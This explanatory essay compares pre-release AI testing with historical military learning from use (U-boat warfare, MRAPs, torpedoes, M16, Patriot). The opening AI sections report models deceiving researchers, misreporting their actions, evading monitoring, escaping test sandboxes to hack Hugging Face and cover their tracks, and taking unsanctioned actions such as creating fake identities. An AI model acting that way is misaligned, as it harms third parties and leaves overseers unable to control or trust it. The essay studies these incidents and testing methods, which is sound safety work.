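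The evidence from forecasts made entirely before a release is limited. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The headline figures for GPT-5.4 use the second set. The first set did better on average than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). OpenAI discloses all this, along with two errors that it corrected to its own disadvantage.

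The largest error was for calculator hacking. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, and instead the rate roughly tripled. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product. They say they have since fixed one likely cause, and that if they had reproduced the product perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

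Deployment Simulation has also had a partial success with calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited simulated conversations with that model, they found the fault, so they would have known about it before release if they had had the method then. But this is only one fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence of how many others the audit would find.

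### A test that depends on earlier use

Deployment Simulation needs data from an earlier deployment. OpenAI could not have used it in 2020 to predict how customers would misuse GPT-3, because it had no customer conversations to replay. In this respect, the method supports the company's claim that releasing one model helps make the next one safer. It also spares people some of the risk, because the new model's mistakes in the test go to a grader instead of a user.

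But this method shares the weakness Trager saw in iterative deployment. People may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one, so the old conversations will not contain those requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. For such rare failures, OpenAI still relies on targeted tests, including some that it built from failures in its internal use.

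Outsiders have less data because OpenAI and its competitors usually cannot share private conversations. As a substitute, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 64 per cent of the time. This is better than guessing and might be enough for an outside auditor to notice a very misleading company report, but not a subtly misleading one.

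### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests find common faults more easily. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). During internal tests, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to do things outside its assigned tasks.

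OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, says the launch was delayed, while Gangwar says it was cancelled.

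This is a good example of what testing can do. OpenAI already knew which faults to look for and could compare the new model with an older one on the same tests. Learning about these faults from users would have been a poor plan, because an agent with access to someone's files and accounts can do damage the first time it exceeds its authority. If it also misreports what it did, the user may never find out, and the feedback loop fails at its second step.

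Hsu and Arnesen reported five weeks later that models in their study behaved worse in such tests than in use, so the tests may have exaggerated the danger. The comparison with the predecessor reduces this concern, although the new model might just have been more prone to misread the tests. Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. If OpenAI was too cautious, it lost some revenue and kept a better product from its customers for a while, but it could still release the model later, whereas releasing a dangerous model might have been much harder to undo.

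Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also welcomed the decision, but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause. If OpenAI fixes GPT-6.1 Astra this way, the tests that revealed the problem will be less useful for checking the repair.

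A company can also find a fault and release the model anyway. When OpenAI launched the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, it warned that the model sometimes tried to evade human monitoring, according to FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026). OpenAI judged this problem acceptable, but less than four weeks later it judged GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour unacceptable. Tests informed both decisions, but OpenAI set the standard for release itself.

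### When the test itself does harm

A failure while testing AI agents can now affect people other than the testers, so testing is not always the safe option people usually think it is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that was supposed to be secure and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to cover their tracks. The break-in happened during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents had also breached OpenAI's own internal systems, and that researchers later discovered a message board the agents had built for themselves.

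Hugging Face was not one of OpenAI's test subjects and had not agreed to any risk. Mizrahi objects to early release because companies experiment on people who have not consented, and that objection therefore applies to some tests as well. Anthropic and Meta have both reported incidents similar to the break-in, in which agents escaped from isolated environments during internal testing.

The AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own in August. It had given agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, agents used that access against real people and systems outside the task. Axios reported 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to tamper with an open-source software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for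 two.

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it could restart most of its work. Companies hope to have a similar feedback loop after release, but here a few testers could stop everything at once.

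OpenAI also became more careful with unreleased models. In August, after internal evaluations, it said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in the first Astra model. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Stricter isolation makes tests safer, but it can also make them less realistic. A test without internet access cannot show everything an agent would do online, and odd gaps in the test environment may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma for Deployment Simulation. An agent can use software tools hundreds of times in one task, and it is often impractical to rebuild the exact state of every system it touched. But if testers let an unreleased model act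 on live systems, the test could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

Their solution is to have a second model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model generates a plausible response. To make the responses more convincing, the researchers gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services. They then had a third model try to pick out the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly chose the simulated record 11.6 per cent of the time when the second model lacked these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had them, about the rate expected from guessing.

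The researchers developed this method with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agents, and used it to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. It is a promising way to test ordinary office work without risk to live systems. However, the record of the original task is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, as it would if it broke out of its test to attack another company.

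## When did use in war reveal and repair what testing had missed?

Britain's campaign against German submarines in the Second World War is one of the clearest cases of armed forces learning from their own operations. Scientists working alongside commanders studied reports of attacks and voyages for patterns the crews had missed, then recommended changes. Two of their findings, on depth charges and on the size of convoys, became standard examples of operational research. The American purchase of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq more than sixty years later also succeeded, but in that case testing continued while the vehicles entered service.

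### Depth charges that exploded too deep

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes underwater. In the first two years of the war, aircraft of the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command usually set theirs to go off at 100 to 150 feet (30 to 45 metres). According to McCue's review of Budiansky's *Blackett's War*, they did so because they arrived overhead, on average, about 50 seconds after a U-boat (a German submarine) dived out of sight, and a U-boat could reach that depth in that time.

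In June 1941 Coastal Command formed an operational research section under the physicist Patrick Blackett, and his colleague E. J. Williams analysed the attacks on U-boats up to August of that year. Only about 1 per cent had definitely sunk the U-boat and another 2.5 per cent had probably done so, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

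Williams found that Coastal Command was wrong to plan for the average attack. A U-boat that had dived 50 seconds earlier might well be at 100 feet, but it had also moved sideways in an unknown direction, and a depth charge that was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet would probably miss it. In about 40 per cent of attacks, however, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. The crew knew where it was, but their depth charges exploded far beneath it. Williams estimated that a U-boat at or just below the surface was about ten times as important a target as one that had been under longer, and recommended a shallower setting and a tighter pattern.

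Engineers could measure the lethal radius of a depth charge on a test range, but peacetime tests could not have shown what share of U-boats would be caught near the surface, because that depended on how alert the German lookouts were.

The repair was slower than popular accounts suggest. In HistoryNet's American version of the story, changing the depth setting from 75 feet to 25 "instantly" made air attacks five times as effective. Coastal Command could not just change the setting, because its depth charges had no firing device that worked shallower than 100 feet. One that worked at 25 feet arrived in July 1942. Timothy Walton (2015), an independent scholar, describes a long effort to persuade the Air Staff, but according to the Air Ministry's history, Coastal Command's staff already understood the importance of surfaced targets. The equipment seems to have been the main obstacle by then,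 but someone could have ordered it earlier. A paper of December 1939 had already pointed out how many U-boats were near the surface when aircraft attacked.

The new setting was only one of several changes that made aircraft deadlier. The lethal share of attacks on visible U-boats rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944, but results were still disappointing at the end of 1942, months after the new firing device arrived. From April 1942 Coastal Command also had depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive. The chance of catching a U-boat inside the lethal sphere grows with the cube of the sphere's radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius would raise that chance by about 73 per cent.

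Photographs taken during attacks then exposed a problem with aiming. Aircrews said they were missing by about 20 yards along the line of flight, which the Air Staff thought reasonable, but the photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards. Instructors had taught crews to aim ahead of the U-boat to allow for its movement, and the crews were overdoing it, so the average stick (a line of depth charges) was centred about 60 yards too far forward. At the time, the scientists and the Air Staff were arguing over whether to drop many small bombs or fewer large ones, when the problem they needed to fix was the aiming.

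Using these measurements, the scientists recommended increasing the distance between depth charges from 36 feet to 100. They calculated that this would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 19 to 26 per cent. Coastal Command accepted the advice in March 1943 and, in its Tactical Instruction 41, told crews to use both the 25-foot setting and the 100-foot spacing.

In about 60 per cent of the sightings in combat reports up to May 1941, the U-boat was already diving or submerged, so it had evidently seen the aircraft first. The scientists had to allow for the true proportion being higher, because crews could not report U-boats that had dived before anyone saw them. The scientists encouraged Coastal Command to paint the undersides and sides of its aircraft white, which made them harder to see against a cloudy sky. Walton reports that this increased detections of U-boats on the surface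 by 20 per cent, though he notes that declining training among U-boat crews may have helped.

Trials deserve perhaps a quarter of the credit for the improvement in attacks. They measured the depth charge's lethal radius, without which Williams could not have shown how badly the old depth setting suited a surfaced U-boat. Coastal Command also had a development unit that tried out new equipment and tactics. But the two most valuable facts, how often U-boats were still near the surface and how badly crews aimed, came from operations. Diagnosis was excellent once somebody collected the data, and repair was the slowest step.

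### Why larger convoys were safer

Blackett moved to the Admiralty, the headquarters of the Royal Navy, in January 1942. There his group studied how to protect convoys, the groups of merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic with warship escorts. The Admiralty believed large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It considered about 40 ships the best size and did not allow more than 60. Under a rule of thumb, a convoy of *N* ships needed at least 3 + *N*/10 escorts, but nobody seemed to know where the rule came from.

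Blackett's group compared convoy losses over the previous two years. According to Blackett's account, as relayed by the military history website Weapons and Warfare, convoys of fewer than 40 ships, with an average of 32, had lost 2.5 per cent of their ships. Larger convoys, with an average of 54, had lost only 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so the number of ships lost hardly depended on the convoy's size.

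The percentages alone were not conclusive, because nobody had assigned ships to convoys at random. Large convoys might have had better weather or a safer route. The group therefore spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly in the accounts of captured U-boat crews. They divided a merchant ship's risk into three parts:

- The chance that a U-boat would sight the convoy was nearly the same for large and small convoys.
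- The chance that the U-boat would get past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter.
- Once inside, a U-boat sank the same number of ships in either case, because even a small convoy contained more targets than it could attack.

Geometry explains why larger convoys are easier to guard. Merchant ships fill an area, while their escorts patrol its edge. If the ships keep the same spacing, doubling their number doubles the area but multiplies the perimeter by only √2, or about 1.4. Suppose two convoys of 30 ships, each with six escorts, sail as one. The combined convoy has 12 escorts on a perimeter 1.4 times as long, so it has about 1.4 times as many escorts per mile. Or the navy could keep the original density with eight or nine escorts and use the others elsewhere. Then a U-boat that finds the convoy sinks as many ships as before, but out of 60 instead of 30, so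 each ship's risk is halved.

The Admiralty's old rule of six escorts for 30 ships and nine for 60 fits this geometry surprisingly well, because it keeps the density of escorts around the perimeter roughly constant. If the navy thought those numbers adequate, it should have preferred the larger convoy.

American data also support this. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), covers 114 convoys that crossed a dangerous part of the North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost 0.9 on average, while those of 30 to 49 and those of 50 to 69 both lost 1.0. All three groups averaged between six and seven escorts. The largest convoys had fewer escorts per mile of perimeter but lost about as many ships as the others, which is better than Blackett's explanation would predict. This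 may be luck, as the chapter warns that the losses were too few for firm statistics.

The American analysts were a little less optimistic about sightings. They estimated that the distance at which U-boats could detect a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships, so doubling a convoy's size would increase that distance by about a quarter. But there would be half as many convoys to find, so total sightings would still fall by more than a third.

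Larger convoys also kept ships waiting longer in port while the convoy assembled, and made ports more crowded. In one American example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port with 30-ship convoys, but 20 in port with 90-ship convoys. With the larger convoys, it delivers about a sixth less cargo over the same period, which is worth accepting only if the danger at sea is serious.

Blackett knew that he was asking the Admiralty to reverse its policy. According to McCue, he finalized his recommendation only after asking himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. After "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing.

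McCue says that a dramatic reduction in losses followed. It is hard to know how much of this was due to convoy size, because the Allies were also getting more long-range aircraft, escort carriers and better radar, and in May 1943 the Germans withdrew from their main Atlantic offensive. There is good evidence that larger convoys were safer, but much weaker evidence that they changed the course of the campaign.

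Most of the delay came before anyone diagnosed the problem. The navy had two years of records but had not compared them by convoy size until Blackett's group did so. Wartime trials contributed almost nothing to the diagnosis or the repair, which required different sailing orders but no new equipment.

The navy also probably did not need so many losses to learn this. In early 1918 the Admiralty printed a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. Nobody acted on it, and it lay in the Admiralty's vaults until after the Second World War, according to The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*. The perimeter argument can be worked out on paper. Still, it was probably the loss figures that persuaded the Admiralty, and McCue says that Blackett's group found the pattern in the data before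 another analyst explained it with geometry.

### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

In February 2005 Marine Corps commanders urgently requested armoured vehicles that could protect their troops from roadside bombs. The Marine Corps decided to supply Humvees, its standard light vehicles, with extra armour. Commanders kept asking for something stronger for another 18 months. In *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, GAO testimony to Congress, Sullivan (2009) calculates that 21 months passed between the first request and the first contract for Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, in November 2006. The first MRAPs arrived three months later.

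People in the field had therefore noticed the failure and understood its cause long before the repair began. Most of the delay came from deciding to buy a different vehicle, not from testing or building one.

The Department of Defense then moved quickly, giving contracts to nine companies and committing to buy at least four vehicles from each. Tests began in March 2007, and in May the Secretary of Defense made MRAPs the department's highest-priority purchase. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who must normally report before full production begins, approved a plan in which testing and production overlapped. The department ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began in late 2007, and thousands more before it ended in June 2008. By July 2009 manufacturers had built 16,204 vehicles, and Congress had provided about $22.7 billion.

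The tests started with crew protection. In later phases, testers used more powerful blasts, added radios and other equipment, and drove vehicles for up to 12,000 miles. This order was sensible because mechanics can repair an unreliable axle or fit a better one, but nobody can undo the harm if armour fails in combat.

The early tests also eliminated bad designs. One company could not deliver its test vehicles on time, and another's did not meet the minimum requirements. Tests found multiple problems with vehicles from two more companies, which had already received larger orders. The department had accepted 110 of these vehicles and never sent them to the troops, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). They made up less than 1 per cent of the 14,173 then on order and, at the programme's average of about $1.4 million per vehicle, would have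 cost roughly $150 million. In return, troops had about 6,600 MRAPs by July 2008, when they might otherwise have been waiting for full production to start.

The vehicles that did reach the troops had faults too. Tests found shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's design, and GAO warned that some changes might mean refitting thousands of vehicles. The Army Evaluation Center rated all the vehicles survivable but listed limitations, including their size, weight and mobility. In interviews, more than 300 soldiers were satisfied overall. They thought the vehicles worked well for supply convoys and clearing bombs from roads, but not for patrols in narrow streets or long drives off-road.

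The vehicles' poor mobility became a much more serious problem in Afghanistan, where the terrain was harder and the roads were worse, and the department began buying an all-terrain version. Testers had already found that the vehicles handled badly, but using them in Afghanistan showed how much this mattered.

Deliberate trials deserve more of the credit here than in either British case, probably more than half. They determined which designs went to war and found most of the known faults. Combat had shown that troops needed better protection, and later showed where the vehicles were unsuitable.

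Neither GAO document compares casualties in MRAPs with those in armoured Humvees, so they are better evidence of fast delivery than of lives saved. The department also bought several incompatible designs, each with its own parts and maintenance procedures, before it knew what they would cost to run. Sullivan thinks other programmes could copy the use of proven technology and simple requirements, but they could not all have top priority and nearly unlimited money.

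### What made the learning possible

Stephen Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that an armed force learns poorly from experience if it measures the wrong thing. Staff collect information to track their performance on the existing measure, so even a lot of it may not reveal that the measure is wrong. Convoy size fits this argument. A convoy of 60 ships that loses three looks worse than a convoy of 20 that loses two, but it has lost 5% of its ships rather than 10%.

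The Germans had a similar problem. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, aimed to sink as much shipping as possible wherever it was easiest. When one area became dangerous, he moved his U-boats to another, and for a time the sinkings continued. Walton argues that moving the boats delayed the Germans in seriously examining their tactics and technology. Dönitz did not turn to scientists for better submarines until summer 1943, when he was already losing.

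*Adaptation under Fire* (2020), by David Barno, a retired American general, and Nora Bensahel, a scholar of defence policy, emphasises doctrine, technology and leadership. These factors help explain why the three repairs took such different amounts of time. Larger convoys required a change of doctrine and leaders willing to approve it. Making depth charges explode at a shallower depth also required a new firing device, which added months. The technology for MRAPs was already on the market, and the delay was mainly due to leadership.

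The historian Williamson Murray, in *Military Adaptation in War* (2011), stresses leaders' willingness to accept evidence against their assumptions, but finds that armed forces more often try to make a war fit their expectations. Coastal Command accepted such evidence fairly well, while American naval officials spent more than a year resisting submariners' complaints about faulty torpedoes. Blackett had direct access to Coastal Command's commander-in-chief, and his scientists could choose their own questions. McCue thinks this freedom was important because the best questions were usually ones the services had not asked.

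Evidence was less persuasive when acting on it could weaken a major mission. Blackett and Williams wanted more long-range bombers to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, which many U-boats crossed to reach the Atlantic, but this could leave fewer aircraft for bombing Germany. Air Marshal John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command in 1943, later wrote that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". Walton says the scientists' analysis overcame the resistance, but McCue credits American insistence on how the British used American-built bombers. McCue's version fits better with the Air Ministry's account, in which Slessor strengthened the patrols only on condition that this took nothing from the convoys or the bombing of Germany.

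The forecast was largely right. Between May and early August 1943, aircraft sank 28 U-boats in and around the bay and damaged 22. Then the U-boats began crossing submerged by day, and 32 crossed in August without a loss. But staying submerged made them much slower to reach the Atlantic, so the patrols still hindered them even when they sank very few. Sternhell and Thorndike conclude that new weapons and countermeasures followed each other so quickly that few lessons of the campaign stayed valid for long. Drone crews in Ukraine have found much the same.

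## Why did some faulty weapons stay in use after soldiers reported them?

In the campaign against the U-boats, scientists found faults that the crews had missed. Users of three American weapons noticed failures themselves, but officials far from the fighting were slow to respond. Submariners complained about their main torpedo for most of two years before the Navy found all its faults. About three years before jamming in Vietnam became a scandal, the Army knew that a new powder was making its M16 rifle fire too fast. Patriot engineers accepted the data they received and corrected the software within days, but the correction reached the battery at Dhahran too late.

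### The torpedo that ran too deep

When American submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, their crews had almost no experience of firing live torpedoes. They fired 66 at enemy ships that month, which Milford (1996), in *U.S. Navy Torpedoes*, thinks was quite possibly more live warheads than the Navy had ever used before. The results were dismal. On 24 December, for example, the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and missed with all of them, according to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an account by the director of the Navy's historical office.

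The Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the Navy's weapons, at first blamed the captains. Its evidence looked good, because every torpedo came with a log of its performance on the test range at Newport, Rhode Island. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history, explains why the logs were misleading. The depth control worked from water pressure, and designers had moved it towards the tail, where it did not respond properly. Newport's depth recorder also worked from water pressure and also sat where the pressure did not match the torpedo's depth, so its readings had the same error and agreed with the depth control.

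Newport's staff occasionally checked the recorder by firing torpedoes through a net and measuring where they made holes. But nets don't hang straight in a current, and when the two methods disagreed, the staff trusted the recorder. Practice torpedoes also carried a buoyant head so crews could recover them, and these heads resembled the real warheads less and less as the Bureau made the warheads heavier. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody measured how far under they went.

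The Navy had at least one clear warning in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned and many came up with mud on their heads from water 90 feet deep. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

Charles Lockwood, who commanded the American submarines based in Western Australia, used a fishing net to test how deep their torpedoes ran. On 20 and 21 June 1942, the submarine Skipjack fired three torpedoes through a net near Albany. They ran 11 feet too deep on average, according to *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan* (Trotter, 2017). The Bureau rejected the result. On 18 July, the submarine Saury fired five more, which all ran deep. The Bureau then did its own tests and on 1 August confirmed an error of 10 feet. The Naval Submarine League says that Lockwood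 risked his career by testing the torpedo without the Bureau's specific approval.

By the time of the net tests, submarines had used more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with very little success. Skipjack's captain, James Coe, had complained in a patrol report that spring about having to travel 8,500 miles to learn that torpedoes did not work. He called it "an undesirable manner of gaining information which might be determined any morning" near a torpedo station.

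### Exploders that fired early or not at all

Once crews corrected for the depth error, more of their torpedoes exploded before reaching the target. The Mark 14 carried the Mark 6 exploder, a secret device meant to detect the change in the earth's magnetic field near a steel hull and set off the warhead under the keel, where ships have no armour. Nobody could expect it to work while torpedoes ran far too deep. At the correct depth, a torpedo entered the ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull and could explode up to 50 feet short.

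The Bureau had developed the exploder for nearly two decades with hardly any live firing. In 1926 a torpedo fitted with it sank an old submarine. The Bureau's history describes a success on the first shot, but the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two shots, one of which passed under the target without exploding. The Navy did no further destructive tests of the device before the war, and it did most of its other tests at a single magnetic latitude, although the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place.

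In 1939 Newport reported premature explosions that it could not explain. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. Until 1941 it kept the exploder so secret that the fleet did not know it existed, so no crew could discover its faults.

During the war, it was hard to tell how often the exploder failed because a premature explosion can look like a hit through a periscope. Submariners thought that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, using combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. The reports were also unreliable because, according to Cox, some captains disconnected the magnetic device without permission, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using more torpedoes on each.

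The Bureau had some grounds for doubting the captains' complaints. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others with less than 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same area. A summary from Pearl Harbor in mid-1943 listed only nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains presumably did shoot badly. But the Bureau could not distinguish bad aim from bad torpedoes by collecting more combat reports. It needed physical tests, which it was slow to do.

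On 24 June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic device on their torpedoes. The Bureau's history dates the order to 24 July, but June is more likely because Cox and the Naval Submarine League both give it, and the League describes the Bureau's query the next day. In the southwest Pacific, outside Nimitz's command, Admiral Ralph Christie kept the device in use until the spring of 1944. He was an experienced torpedo designer and feared that if everyone gave up on the device, nobody would ever perfect it.

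Crews now had to rely on direct hits, and many torpedoes that hit did not explode. On 24 July 1943 the submarine USS Tinosa attacked a Japanese tanker of about 19,000 tons and stopped it with its first two salvos. Tinosa then fired at the motionless tanker from an ideal angle, and none of these torpedoes exploded. The Naval Submarine League counts eight such shots, while Defense Media Network counts eleven duds. According to the Bureau's history, Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes and claimed 12 hits. The captain, Dan Daspit, took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where examiners found it in good condition.

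The fault was in the firing pin, which had to move at right angles to the torpedo's path. When a torpedo struck a ship squarely, the sudden deceleration, about 500 times the force of gravity, pressed the pin against its guide rails, and friction kept it from striking the primer hard enough. A torpedo that struck at an angle slowed less abruptly and was more likely to explode, so crews with better aim got more duds. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but later torpedoes were faster and the new spring was too weak for them.

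Lockwood, who now commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff. His staff also dropped ten dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven of the exploders failed. The Bureau found the same problem when it fired at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay. The Pearl Harbor submariners made lighter firing pins, and on 30 September the submarine Barb left on patrol with 20 modified torpedoes.

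The Navy took 21 months of war to isolate all three defects, according to the historian Clay Blair, whom Defense Media Network quotes. Reports of failed attacks did not lead to prompt fixes because the Navy had not established whether the captain, the depth control or the exploder was at fault. The overlap between the faults made this hard, but Milford is right to put most of the blame on the refusal to check quickly, since tests with the net and the steel plate produced clear results as soon as someone ran them.

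### A rifle tested with the wrong powder

The M16 was a light automatic rifle that the Army bought without the usual development process. By mid-1967 many soldiers in Vietnam had written home about jammed rifles. According to the history site Bunk, parents sent enough of these letters to members of Congress to prompt an inquiry. A House Armed Services subcommittee led by Richard Ichord of Missouri published its findings that October in the *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967).

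An Army panel then reviewed more than 3,500 documents and answered the findings one by one in the *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968). Its concessions are particularly good evidence because the Army had strong reason to contest any finding it could.

Eugene Stoner had designed the rifle for a powder with extruded grains, made by Du Pont. In 1964 the Army learned that Du Pont could not mass-produce this powder to the required specification, according to Time's *Powder Pains*. Olin Mathieson began supplying most of the ammunition, loaded instead with ball powder, which made the rifle's mechanism run faster. Stoner told the subcommittee that the bolt then opens sooner, while gas pressure is still holding the brass cartridge case against the chamber walls, and pulls harder on the case. The extractor can tear through the rim and leave the case stuck. To clear it, a soldier had to push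 a rod down the barrel, possibly under fire.

Colt, the manufacturer, told a military technical committee in March 1964 that ball powder pushed the rate of fire above the specification. It later warned that more than half its rifles would fail the acceptance test if it had to use both powders. Officials allowed it to test with the old powder alone. By September 1966, American forces in Vietnam had used about 99 million rounds, and 89 million of them contained ball powder. The Army was therefore accepting rifles based on tests with ammunition that few soldiers had. The Army's panel agreed with the subcommittee on these points.

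The panel accepted that ball powder was the main contributor to malfunctions overall, but it blamed the most serious kind, the stuck case, on poor cleaning, worn extractors and corroded chambers. Bartocci, writing in Small Arms Review, also thinks the main mistake was failing to plate the chamber with chrome, which protects steel from rust.

Both explanations are probably partly right, since a pitted chamber grips the cartridge case and a faster mechanism pulls on it before it has come loose. The rifle's good performance in its early trials, when it also had an unplated chamber, is only weak evidence for the powder explanation, because those rifles were new and their chambers may not have had time to corrode.

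Cleaning would have helped with either cause, but soldiers often lacked the equipment. In June 1963 the rifle's project manager forwarded a request for a special chamber brush, but the Army did not award a contract for it until May 1966. In February 1968 some riflemen in Vietnam still had no brush, although there were enough in the country. Many soldiers were also poorly trained in rifle care, and some were lubricating their ammunition.

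Nobody knows how many people died because of the jamming. On 23 May 1967, according to *This Day In History*, a congressman read out a letter in which a Marine claimed that jammed rifles had caused almost all the American deaths in the battle for Hill 881. One Marine could hardly have known how every casualty died, so his claim is not a reliable count. But the Defense Department acknowledged that August a "serious increase in frequency of malfunctions".

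Some faulty weapons stayed in use mainly because institutions resisted acting on soldiers' reports. The Army had known about the faster rate of fire since 1964, and in February 1966 its Frankford Arsenal reported that ball powder also caused more malfunctions than the old powder. But separate commands were responsible for rifles and ammunition, and the project manager attributed the high rate of fire to poor quality control at the factory. A government inspector there tightened the checks on chambers only after reading about the jamming in newspapers, roughly six months after the Army had received reports of excessive malfunctions, and too many chambers then failed those checks.

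The panel conceded that some officials were also prejudiced against the rifle. For instance, people complained that the M16 was not lethal enough at 600 to 900 metres while promoting an experimental weapon that only had to be lethal out to 400 metres.

The subcommittee said that the failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". The panel rejected that charge because it found no evidence of wilful neglect. It noted that commanders in Vietnam had urgently requested the rifle in December 1965 and that the rifle gave infantry units much more firepower. This is a fair defence of sending the rifle, and perhaps of using ball powder when the original was scarce, but it does not excuse a three-year wait for a brush or an acceptance test that avoided the known problem.

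### How the Patriot's clock error grew

The clock error that disabled the Patriot at Dhahran came from rounding 1/10. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. In binary, 1/10 is 0.0001100110011…, which repeats forever, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it.

*The Patriot Missile Failure* describes the fraction as cut off 24 places after the binary point, but this would have produced an error of only 0.13 seconds after 100 hours. The published error of 0.3433 seconds matches a cut after 23 places, presumably because the remaining bit held the sign. The calculation is as follows:

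- Multiplying 1/10 by 2^23 gives 838,860.8. The computer dropped the 0.8, so its stored value was too small by 0.8/2^23, or about 0.0000000954.
- In 100 hours there are 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- Multiplying the two gives an error of 0.3433 seconds.

GAO's figure of 687 metres for the resulting shift in the search area implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second.

However, the radar predicted a Scud's next position using the interval between two times, so it did not need the exact time of day. If both times had nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other would remove most of it. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why this did not happen. The software had a more accurate routine for converting time, but programmers had not inserted it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. This incomplete improvement made the old rounding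 error dangerous, because the computer was now subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole accumulated error remained.

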